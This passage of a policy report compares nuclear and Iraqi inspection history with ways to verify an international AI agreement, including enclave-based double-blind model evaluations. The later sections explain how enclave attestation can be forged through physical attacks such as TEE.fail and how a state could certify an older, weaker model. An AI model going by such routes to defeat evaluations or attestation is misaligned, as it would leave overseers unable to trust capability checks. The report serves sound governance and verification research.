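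Other claims are weaker. Ritter alleged that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it, but CBS News noted that he did not prove everything he claimed. Vest and Madsen point out that news reports disagreed about which agencies were involved and how they operated.

### The strikes of December 1998

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in August 1998 but promised in November to resume. In mid-December Butler reported that Iraq had not fully kept this promise. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and Britain had expected a negative report and had ordered an attack on 13 December. The inspectors left on 16 December, and the bombing, Operation Desert Fox, began the same day. It lasted four nights and used about 415 cruise missiles.

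Defense Secretary William Cohen said that the strikes had reduced Iraq's ability to deliver chemical and biological weapons and to wage war on its neighbours (Kozaryn, 1998, *Four Nights; 100 Targets*). The target list had a different emphasis. Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, published this breakdown from military sources, in which WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction:

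| Category | Targets | Hit | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | 20 | 18 | Palaces, ruling-party and intelligence headquarters, state broadcasting |
| "WMD security" | 18 | 18 | Headquarters and barracks of the forces guarding Saddam |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 | Bases and headquarters of elite army units |
| WMD industry and production | 12 | 12 | Missile plants, a university biological research centre |
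| Air defences | 34 | 24 | Sites that could threaten attacking aircraft |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 | Two that might have housed drones for biological attack |
| Economic | 1 | 1 | An oil distribution point near Basra |

Arkin counted 49 of the 100 targets as parts of the regime itself and only 13 as weapons facilities. The label "WMD security" makes the list look more focused on disarmament than it was, but it is partly accurate, because the forces it covered both guarded Saddam and hid weapons.

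The most direct evidence that inspections guided the bombing is Arkin's statement that the attackers based their targeting folders on UNSCOM's folders on particular buildings. He relied on the target list and on conversations with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew the planning, but he did not name them or publish any folder. The target list provides some support for his account. The coalition bombed only two installations connected with Saddam's protection in 1991, but such sites, including the barracks of individual battalions, made up a fifth of the targets in 1998. Some of the 1998 leadership targets were places the Americans had not known about in 1991.

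But the United States also had satellites, defectors and its own eavesdropping, and nothing published shows which source supplied which address. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that the intelligence Washington kept had been of little value against the Iraqi government, though these officials had good reason to play it down. Access gained through UNSCOM probably helped to select regime targets, but the public evidence cannot show how much.

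Arkin reports that UNSCOM cameras covered all the suspected missile plants and that inspectors had listed individual pieces of equipment that Iraq could not replace, so the attackers hardly needed spies to target these plants. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, would bomb only sites that planners had identified with great certainty. This ruled out suspected chemical and biological production sites, which nobody could locate precisely enough. The attackers therefore struck plants that Iraq had opened to inspection and left alone any weapons sites it had hidden. State A's declared data centres would be in more danger than its secret ones if an attacker applied Zinni's rule.

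### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Iraq had suspended its banned programs by 1996 and had no banned weapons left, but it kept blocking inspectors. Coe and Vaynman draw their explanation largely from a 2018 study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who argues that Saddam was protecting his own security. The Special Security Organization was responsible for both hiding weapons programs and guarding Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would also have shown how to reach him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him.

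Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to test their theory. They argue that outside intelligence could not reassure Washington, while inspections thorough enough to do so would have endangered Saddam's rule. They name a third-party monitor as one way to solve this problem, but warn that a rival might penetrate the monitor, citing UNSCOM as an example.

The best evidence for Koblentz's view comes from captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials, who were not speaking for a foreign audience, discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. The pattern of obstruction is weaker evidence. Almost all the obstructed visits involved palaces or security sites, but Iraq would have blocked the same sites whether it was hiding missiles or Saddam's bodyguards, because the same men looked after both.

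In June 1996, after standoffs at bases of the Special Republican Guard, Iraq agreed to open all its facilities, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. According to the Washington Institute, Iraq continued to obstruct inspections. This is some evidence that security was not Iraq's only motive, but Saddam had little reason to trust UNSCOM's promise, as inspectors began carrying scanners that same year.

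Security concerns also don't explain Iraq's conduct in the early years well. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a building with documents about nuclear weapons work, which looks like concealment. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based largely on captured Iraqi records, argues that Saddam at first destroyed weapons in secret and admitted only what his opponents already knew, because he feared that admitting more would bring further punishment. When his son-in-law defected in 1995 and revealed much of the rest, Iraq handed over a large store of documents. But the new disclosures made foreign governments more suspicious, and sanctions remained.

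On this account, Saddam stopped cooperating because he had concluded that complying would gain him nothing. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, also reported that the regime equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions.

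Braut-Hegghammer (2020) adds in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates, so some of what outsiders saw as defiance may have been disorder. Koblentz found no evidence for the once-popular explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* found nothing new to support it.

The explanations based on sanctions and security are more compatible than the disagreement between their proponents suggests. Fear for Saddam's safety explains which sites Iraq kept closed to inspectors, and despair over sanctions explains why it later ended cooperation altogether. American efforts to remove Saddam increased both the fear and the despair.

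The evidence does not support Coe and Vaynman's stronger claim that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had exposed only weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* cites several signs that President George W. Bush had decided by mid-2002 to remove Saddam, whatever inspectors might find. Coe and Vaynman's model also leaves out the case of a state that has disarmed but still looks guilty, as Iraq did after 1995. Iraq had secretly destroyed both the weapons and many of the records, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone.

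### What UNMOVIC changed

In 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, and that monitoring should be used only to carry out Security Council resolutions (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed its own inspectors. Its chairman, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to pass only from governments to the inspectorate. UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the invasion of March 2003.

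UN contracts would have stopped governments from choosing and paying inspectors, but they would not have changed the inspectors' private loyalties. The United States still supplied 30 of UNMOVIC's inspectors, more than any other country, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. Pay was also not the main cause of UNSCOM's trouble. Ritter was on the UN payroll when he first urged his chairman to seek help from Israeli intelligence, and Ekéus, a UN official, approved the scanners.

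A strict one-way rule would have prohibited the debriefings at Gateway and the arrangement under which Washington kept whatever UNSCOM did not need. But UNSCOM could not decode Iraqi messages by itself, so it would have had to hire its own codebreakers or stop intercepting them. Leaks are harder to prevent with aerial photography, because an inspectorate that borrows a spy plane has to tell the owner where to fly it, which itself reveals the sites it suspects.

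The rule would have helped least with the bugged camera system, because the technicians were already acting without permission. To catch them, UNSCOM would have needed its own engineers, able to take the equipment apart and recognise anything that did not belong.

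## Warhead checks that return only yes or no

UNSCOM's rigged cameras are a simple case of a problem that weapons laboratories have studied for about thirty years, in which two governments must rely on one instrument although each suspects the other of tampering with it. The laboratories were preparing for treaties that would limit nuclear warheads themselves. Past agreements between Washington and Moscow limited weapons that were ready for use, which satellites and fairly simple inspections could count. Warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement sit in sealed containers, and their owner (the "host") could put a dummy in a container and keep the real warhead. But the host cannot let an inspector look inside, because the design is one of its most closely guarded secrets and the NPT forbids nuclear-armed members to help other states build such weapons.

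The usual answer is an information barrier, a machine that takes over the certifier's job and shows the inspector only a coloured light.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a machine from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons while the material was still in its classified shapes. The participants considered four options, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Shea, who headed the project's IAEA office. The least ambitious covered only unclassified material, and the most ambitious followed warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The participants chose to accept classified items without trying to prove that these were warheads or parts of warheads. Proof would have required stored "templates" of real warheads, which raised much greater security concerns.

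They also looked for an instrument that could not pick up anything secret, but found none, so they chose powerful instruments and hid the readings. The machine would check three things: whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material, and whether the mass exceeded a threshold agreed for each site. A germanium detector could check the first two, because each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies. To find the mass, the machine combined the detector's readings with a neutron count.

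*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) sets out the specification for the information barrier. Shielding around the detectors and computers blocks electromagnetic signals in both directions. The software is stored in read-only memory, and the classified readings are held in memory that is erased when the power is cut. The operator has only a few switches, and each data line carries information one way. If anyone opens the system during a classified measurement, a separate circuit called the "security watchdog" cuts the power.

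The system also has an open mode for unclassified samples, in which inspectors can see all the data and test the machine on material of known composition before it switches to secure mode and shows only lights. This test is useful only if the machine behaves the same way in both modes, since a rigged machine could measure correctly in open mode and show green whenever the data were hidden. The designers therefore used one computer to control the modes and another to take the measurements. No information can pass from the first to the second, so the measuring computer receives no signal indicating which mode is on.

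American laboratories demonstrated prototypes in 1999 and 2000. At the second demonstration, the Russian visitors chose which sample to measure again, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*. Both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, and engineers took a long time to trace them because the barrier also hid the diagnostic data. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes to the host alone, but added that this new connection between the host and the machine would need its own one-way barrier to reassure the inspector.

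Russia built the full system, called AVNG, at its nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues) describes a three-day test in June 2009, with the mass threshold set at 2 kg. The operators measured three certified plutonium sources and an "imitator" that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights were correct every time. For example, a 3.5 kg source with an isotope ratio of 0.07 turned all three lights green. The operators also opened doors during measurements, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut down as designed.

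The American observers followed the work by telephone from a conference room in an open area and watched a video of it each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments, and each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in that day's recording. The test showed that the machine worked on known material, but it was a weaker test of cheating, because the operators made only one plutonium measurement in secure mode, on a source whose contents everyone knew. The listed measurements also left out a fourth source, which would have been the hardest to classify because its mass of 2 kg and ratio of 0.10 lay on the two thresholds.

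By then the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years. Shea reports that Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but that the Bush and Putin administrations halted the work. The working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists questions that were still open: how to check the equipment, how to pay for inspections (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year) and how to ensure the material never returned to weapons. Mayhew thinks more time would probably have settled them, and mainly blames fading political support for the initiative's end.

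### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. To avoid giving Norway any weapons information, they built their barrier to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that stood in for plutonium. They also swapped roles in a June 2009 exercise in Norway, where Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state "Torland", which was dismantling a bomb, and Britons played inspectors from "Luvania".

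The barrier was a portable, battery-powered unit with a germanium detector. It showed green if the declared material was present and red if there was none or too little, then deleted its readings. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that inspectors used it four times as the object moved through dismantlement, and that it confirmed the material each time. The hosts covered equipment with shrouds, took away phones and watches, and checked the inspectors' notes, but the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, so some of them could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts also learned that individually harmless answers could become sensitive when combined, and that it might be safer to collect all the requests before agreeing to any. State A would have the same difficulty with power readings and network diagrams.

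The barrier could confirm only that the expected material was present, so the exercise did not prove that the object was a bomb of the declared type. Inspectors had to rely on the host's documents for the rest. They need to know that an item is a warhead before they can follow it through dismantlement, and specialists call this the *initialisation problem*.

A second exercise, held in 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, put more weight on security. The hosts refused to supply building plans or explain how the container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detector would work on the container. They also left with an incomplete picture of the building's purpose. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) also describes tests of an improved barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and on standard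 samples in 2014. This version could check whether the isotope ratio passed a threshold. Its makers stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult to use in real inspections.

No treaty has adopted either machine. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. Politics explains why the Trilateral Initiative ended when it did, but Kütt and Glaser also point out that nobody has found a good way to show that a machine contains no hidden switches or side channels. That problem would remain even if governments were willing.

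### Who builds the machine

The host fears that the machine contains a hidden transmitter or memory that would carry the host's secrets away, while the inspector fears that someone has rigged the green light. In the field's terms, "certification" satisfies the host that secrets are safe, and "authentication" satisfies the inspector that the result is true (Marleau 2015, *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*). Either check is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to handle the machine before the measurement.

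Mayhew explains that if the IAEA had supplied the equipment for the Trilateral Initiative, the United States and Russia would have examined it by methods they would not disclose. They might have rejected it without giving a reason, or never returned it. If they had accepted it, the agency would have had to check that they had not altered it. *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, points out that a host that supplies the equipment can protect its secrets by keeping the measurement in its own building and under its own control. But the inspector then has to trust the host's machine.

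The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. This works because the design does not need to be secret. According to a report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, a barrier conceals the measurements, but the inspector may know everything about how the machine processes them. For AVNG, American experts helped write the specifications and followed the construction. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues add in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the builders used standard electronic modules with well-defined functions, which makes it easier to see whether a part belongs there.

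A shared design does not prove that the machine in the room follows it. One solution is to make several identical copies. The host checks them all and has the last chance to look for transmitters. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dismantle. Suppose the inspector dismantles three of ten copies, and dismantling always exposes a rigged one. The host then does best to rig two, but the inspector uses a rigged copy without detecting the cheating only about 13% of the time. Rigging more copies would increase the chance that the inspector uses one, but also the chance that the inspector finds one. The inspector can't dismantle everything after the measurement. In the UK–Norway design, the host could hand over every module for checks after use except the one that had processed the secret data.

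The calculation also assumes that the inspector would recognise a rigged part, which is hard with modern chips. Kütt and Glaser therefore built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that has only about 4,200 transistors, with features 8 microns wide. Its designers never imagined it would be used on warheads, so they are unlikely to have planted a back door for that purpose. This argument is stronger for old chips from a trustworthy source than for new copies, and it applies only to the processor. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* instead proposes, as its title suggests, supplying the electronics and the built-in software separately.

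### Measuring without recording the secret

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston wanted to avoid most of these problems. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, they argued that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder for either side to check. Their alternative, which they published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), is to make a measurement whose result is not secret, so there is nothing to hide afterwards.

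The method compares each inspected item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the item to a set of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons than thin ones, so the counts would normally form an image of the inside. To prevent this, the host preloads the detectors, which means exposing them to neutrons beforehand, with no inspector present. Each preload is the complement of the reference warhead's count at that position. With N as the agreed total, R as the expected count behind the reference warhead and X as the expected count behind the inspected item, each detector should end up at:

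(N − R) + X

If the item matches the reference, X equals R and the total is N at every position. The inspector sees a flat result with no image, the same result the detectors would have given with nothing in front of them, and so learns only that the items match.

Suppose that N is 1,000, and that a cheating host presents a fake with lighter metal in front of detector A:

| | Count through a genuine item | Preload | Total, genuine item | Count through the fake | Total, fake |
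|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, behind dense metal | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Detector B, behind a gap | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Real counts vary because neutrons arrive at random. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a count with a mean of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32. The fake's total at detector A is almost five standard deviations too high.

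This noise also protects the secret. If the host could set the preloads to exactly 700 and 200, the only random variation would come from neutrons that had passed through the warhead. The standard deviation would then be about 17 for detector A's total and 28 for detector B's, and after enough measurements the inspector could work out the hidden counts from the spread. But a preload made with neutrons has Poisson noise too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is another Poisson count, so both totals have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32, and the inspector can't work out the hidden counts from either.

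A host might prepare a false preload that matches its fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare a set of detectors for every item, including the reference, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item. With one reference and one fake, the host has an even chance of being caught in each round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. For n items including the reference, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, show that the host's chance of escaping in one round is at most:

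1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

β is the chance that a mismatched item passes by luck. With ten items and β at 0.1, the result is 0.19, which Philippe and colleagues think may be enough to deter cheating. Repeating the test reduces it further. A host that cheats also risks exposing its own secrets, because a mismatch leaves part of an image on the detectors. An honest host that makes a mistake with a preload would run the same risk.

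Philippe and colleagues then tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A droplet turns into a lasting bubble when a neutron hits it hard enough, so a detector can keep counting over several exposures without electronics. In place of a warhead they used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood, with seven detectors behind them. They compared one matching arrangement and four altered ones with the reference. They repeated each measurement ten times and added up the results, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

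The matching arrangement gave a p-value of 0.47, meaning that random noise alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one measured 47% of the time. Swapping left and right, adding a steel cube and removing one were all easy to detect, with p-values below 10^-15. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave 0.013, so an inspector with a 5% cut-off would have rejected the item and one with a 1% cut-off would have accepted it. The experiment used a single viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It showed that the principle works, but not that the method could expose a well-made fake warhead.

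The detectors remove the risk of hidden circuits, but other side channels remain. The inspector must not see the preloaded tubes before the measurement or test how radioactive the neutrons have made them, since either could reveal the preload. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an alternative method that also protects the data without electronics or software.

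With this method, the initialisation problem becomes how to confirm that the reference warhead is real. If the host supplies a fake reference and matching fakes, every item passes. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a weapon in active service that the inspector chooses. A state is unlikely to fill its deployed missiles with dummies, because it would be disarming itself.

### What State A could use

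Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes developing a way to inspect AI chips without exposing private data, which the history of warhead checks suggests could take a long time. Baker is also fairly unconcerned about disclosing locations, since nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But each superpower also had submarines at sea, which a list of bases would not help an enemy find. State A has no such reserve if all its chips are in declared data centres.

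State A and its rival could borrow much of the barrier's design. Together they could build a computer that reads State A's job logs and shows green if no run has passed 10^27 FLOP. They could test it on invented logs in open mode, keep the computer that does the arithmetic separate from the one that controls the modes, and let the inspector pick copies at random to dismantle. A processor as simple as the 6502 might be able to add up job records, but rerunning part of an AI training job to check that the records were true would take chips with billions of transistors. Some designers of AI verification therefore try to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

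The comparison method is much less useful for checking State A's claim. It works for warheads because those of one type are meant to be identical. State A's claim covers everything its computers did, and no template exists for "far from the threshold". Two years of computing that State A reported honestly could differ as much from each other as from a year it lied about. Inspectors might compare a chip with a trusted chip of the same model to look for tampering, but that would not show what the chip had been used for.

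A threshold on compute is closer to the Trilateral Initiative's question about mass. But that check could measure gamma rays from the plutonium itself, whereas a compute check would rely on logs written by State A. Even a zero-knowledge proof about those logs would miss anything they left out. Systems for tracking warheads have the same limit. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype, tested in simulation, that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check declarations about warheads without revealing sensitive operational data. The prototype combines hash functions, including Russia's GOST standard, so that neither side has to rely entirely on the other's cryptography. State A could combine hash functions in the same way for its daily commitments.

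In the UK–Norway exercise, the inspectors needed the barrier only for the container declared to hold the weapon. They checked all the others with ordinary radiation detectors, because measuring an empty container reveals no secrets. State A's remaining chips would be running commercial and military work that it also wants to hide, so inspectors would need some kind of barrier for all of those chips.

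## Testing a model's capability inside a secure enclave

State A could keep inspectors away from most of its computing by having its models' capabilities certified instead of its past chip use. The check would need a copy of each model and a good test, and both could stay secret if the test ran inside a secure enclave. Companies and government institutes have tried this since 2024, but not between rival states.

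Suppose State A and its rival accept an independent test-maker, who writes 200 AI research tasks and shows them to nobody. The two governments divide the possible scores into five equal bands and treat anything above 60% as past the threshold. The certificate would give only State A's band.

### From committed weights to a single band

State A first commits to the model by publishing a hash of its *weights*. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted and that determine the model's answers.

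Both sides then approve the program that will load the model, set the tasks, grade the answers and turn the score into a band. But the program may contain secrets too, because State A's part shows how its model is built and the test-maker's part shows how the test works. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out passages of its code as long as those passages call only functions from an agreed list. A model's code consists largely of standard mathematical operations from public software libraries. If no function on the list can send data out of the enclave, the hidden passages cannot do so either.

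Next, someone starts the enclave, and both sides check it by remote attestation. The manufacturer has burnt secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer has also published certificates that authenticate the matching public key. As the machine starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the test program, is hashed by the layer before it, which then hands over control. The chip then signs a report that contains all the hashes.

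Each side checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the report contains a random number it has just sent, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. It then compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. Either side can work out the correct hashes by building the software from public source code, since building the same source always produces an identical file. Neither can do this for the lowest layer, the chip's microcode and firmware, because the manufacturer keeps that code closed.

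The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. State A uses it to encrypt the weights, and the test-maker uses it to encrypt the tasks, so only the enclave that passed the checks can read them. The enclave hashes the weights and stops if the result differs from State A's commitment. Otherwise it runs the test, signs a statement, and shuts down, which erases its memory. The statement has this form, where H stands for a hash:

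Sign[H(weights), H(test program), H(tasks), H(enclave software), band]

The rival receives four meaningless strings and a capability band. The strings prevent State A from passing off one model's result as another's and the test-maker from changing the tasks afterwards. The enclave acts as the certifier because only it has access to both the weights and the tasks.

### The 2024 pilot with stand-in secrets

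OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried much of this procedure in 2024 with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial as the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

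Both organisations used public material instead of real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, instead of one of its own models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, instead of a confidential test. Each organisation put its item on its own server, together with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents.

A researcher from either organisation could use the mock versions to write the evaluation code. The researcher submitted the code with rules on how the enclave could use the two items and who would receive the result. Both organisations reviewed and signed all the code, and they could check the enclave through attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It then received both items over an encrypted channel, ran the code, released the result only to the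 researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

Under this arrangement, AISI did not need a copy of the weights, and Anthropic did not need the questions. Both could see the evaluation code and a log of every action in the project. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, the internal design that a developer of an unreleased model would normally want to hide.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the items, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest creating and approving the job, which is likely to take two hostile governments much longer.

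The pilot tested this approval process, not the enclave's resistance to attack. It did not try to hide a model's architecture or run a model across many chips. Trask and colleagues warn that in larger clusters the timing of messages between GPUs could become a side channel. The test was also far too small to put a model in a band, because a model that can answer half of all such questions would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time.

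### What the enclave costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that produces a signed statement much like State A's. The protocol ties the hashes of the model, the audit code and the audit data to one overall result and publishes the statement in a public log. Users can later ask for proof that the model they are using is the one the auditor tested.

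The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, using ordinary processors and no GPU. It used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. The model received 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The table compares the model in the enclave with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with a less compressed version on a GPU. A token is a word or part of a word.

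| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave alone made the work 2.2 times as expensive, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU multiplied the price by another 21.7. In total, the work was about 48 times as expensive as on the GPU and ran at roughly a hundredth of the speed.

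Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a GPU, so it should fall. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished version on GPUs with enclaves to have an overhead of perhaps five times, while *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* cites a loss of less than 5% for the GPU enclave itself. For State A, time matters more than money. If each of the 200 tasks took a million tokens, running them on the prototype would cost about $11,600 but take almost three and a half years on a single machine. The GPU would take about 11 days. These figures are for a small model, and a larger one would be slower.

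Preparing an audit also takes work. According to the abstract of *Cove*, a proposal for reusable audit procedures, existing enclave audits need a custom protocol for each scheme and must establish the chain of trust again each time.

### The 2026 trial with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a larger trial, in which Google had to protect its model's weights and the testers had to protect their prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to an exam that is worthless if the student has seen the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks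 and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, using its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AVERI test ran on one H100 and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. This was an advance on 2024 because two organisations with secrets trusted the method enough to use it.

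State A's rival would find several of the compromises hard to accept. Google could not easily rebuild Gemini from open-source components alone, so some of the code was neither inspected nor covered by the list of permitted functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and obtain identical files, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to check the enclave. AVERI could reasonably trust a company with a reputation to lose, but under the same arrangement between rivals, State A would control the test of its own model and help to verify it.

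The enclave also released more than a band, because AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them themselves. To release only a band, the enclave would need an automatic grader that both sides had approved. Such a grader is easy to build for multiple-choice questions but much harder for AI research.

Model size is a further limit. The H100 in the trial had 80 GB of memory, but a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need about 1,000 GB, or at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues therefore name clusters of linked enclaves as the next step for *Double Blind Evals*. They also report that legal agreements and code review, not computing costs, are now the main bottleneck.

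### Who can open the machine

The trials were between organisations that wanted to cooperate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how two governments might check each other's models when either might cheat with all the resources of a state. They required a test to use the right model, keep both sides' secrets, and measure what it is supposed to measure. For simple evaluations, they considered the first two requirements nearly solved in theory, but they doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a government. Nvidia had not designed its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks.

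Researchers confirmed that doubt a year later. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack on enclaves built with current Intel and AMD processors. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) described the attack as cheap and simple, and noted that it defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

The attack broke the assumption that a person with physical access to a machine cannot learn its chip's secret keys. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that attestation is supposed to let a user rely on the chip instead of its operator. But the researchers obtained keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", according to The Hacker News (2025).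 Someone with an attestation key can sign a genuine-looking report for software that is running without any protection. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also affected Nvidia, because its GPU attestation depends on an enclave in the main processor.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel (2025) said physical attacks of this type remained outside the scope of its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no countermeasures. After Battering RAM, a related attack on older machines published a few weeks earlier, Intel had urged customers to protect their equipment physically and pointed to an optional encryption feature in some of its processors. The researchers behind that attack said no software or firmware update could fix the flaw, according to SecurityWeek.

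This is reasonable for a company that sells to cloud customers, whose main worry is a dishonest administrator or another customer's software. It does not help State A, because somebody has to host the machine. If State A hosts it, State A might forge the attestation and certify any band it likes, and if the rival hosts it, the rival might steal the weights. Both trials combined chips from the families that TEE.fail affected. *Double Blind Evals* assumes that a cloud provider could break the guarantees only by colluding with the chip manufacturer, but a provider that can take its own machines apart may not need the manufacturer's help.

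Guards, seals and cameras around the machine would reduce this risk, and a jointly run facility could provide them. They would do less to prevent attacks through software. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a later study in which researchers used the host machine's software to trace patterns in how an Intel enclave used its memory. AMD treats such side channels as known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets.

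Even with physical security, the states would also have to trust the vendor. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese government would have to believe that the US government had not obtained their signing keys. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makes of enclave, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts most. This makes a forged result harder to pass off, but it makes theft easier, because breaking any one enclave could leak the weights. State A might accept the method for the test tasks, which the test-maker can replace, but refuse it for the model.

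### A weaker model in place of the real one

Even with perfect hardware, the test would prove only that the tested weights match the hash State A published. State A could publish the hash of an older model and withhold its best one.

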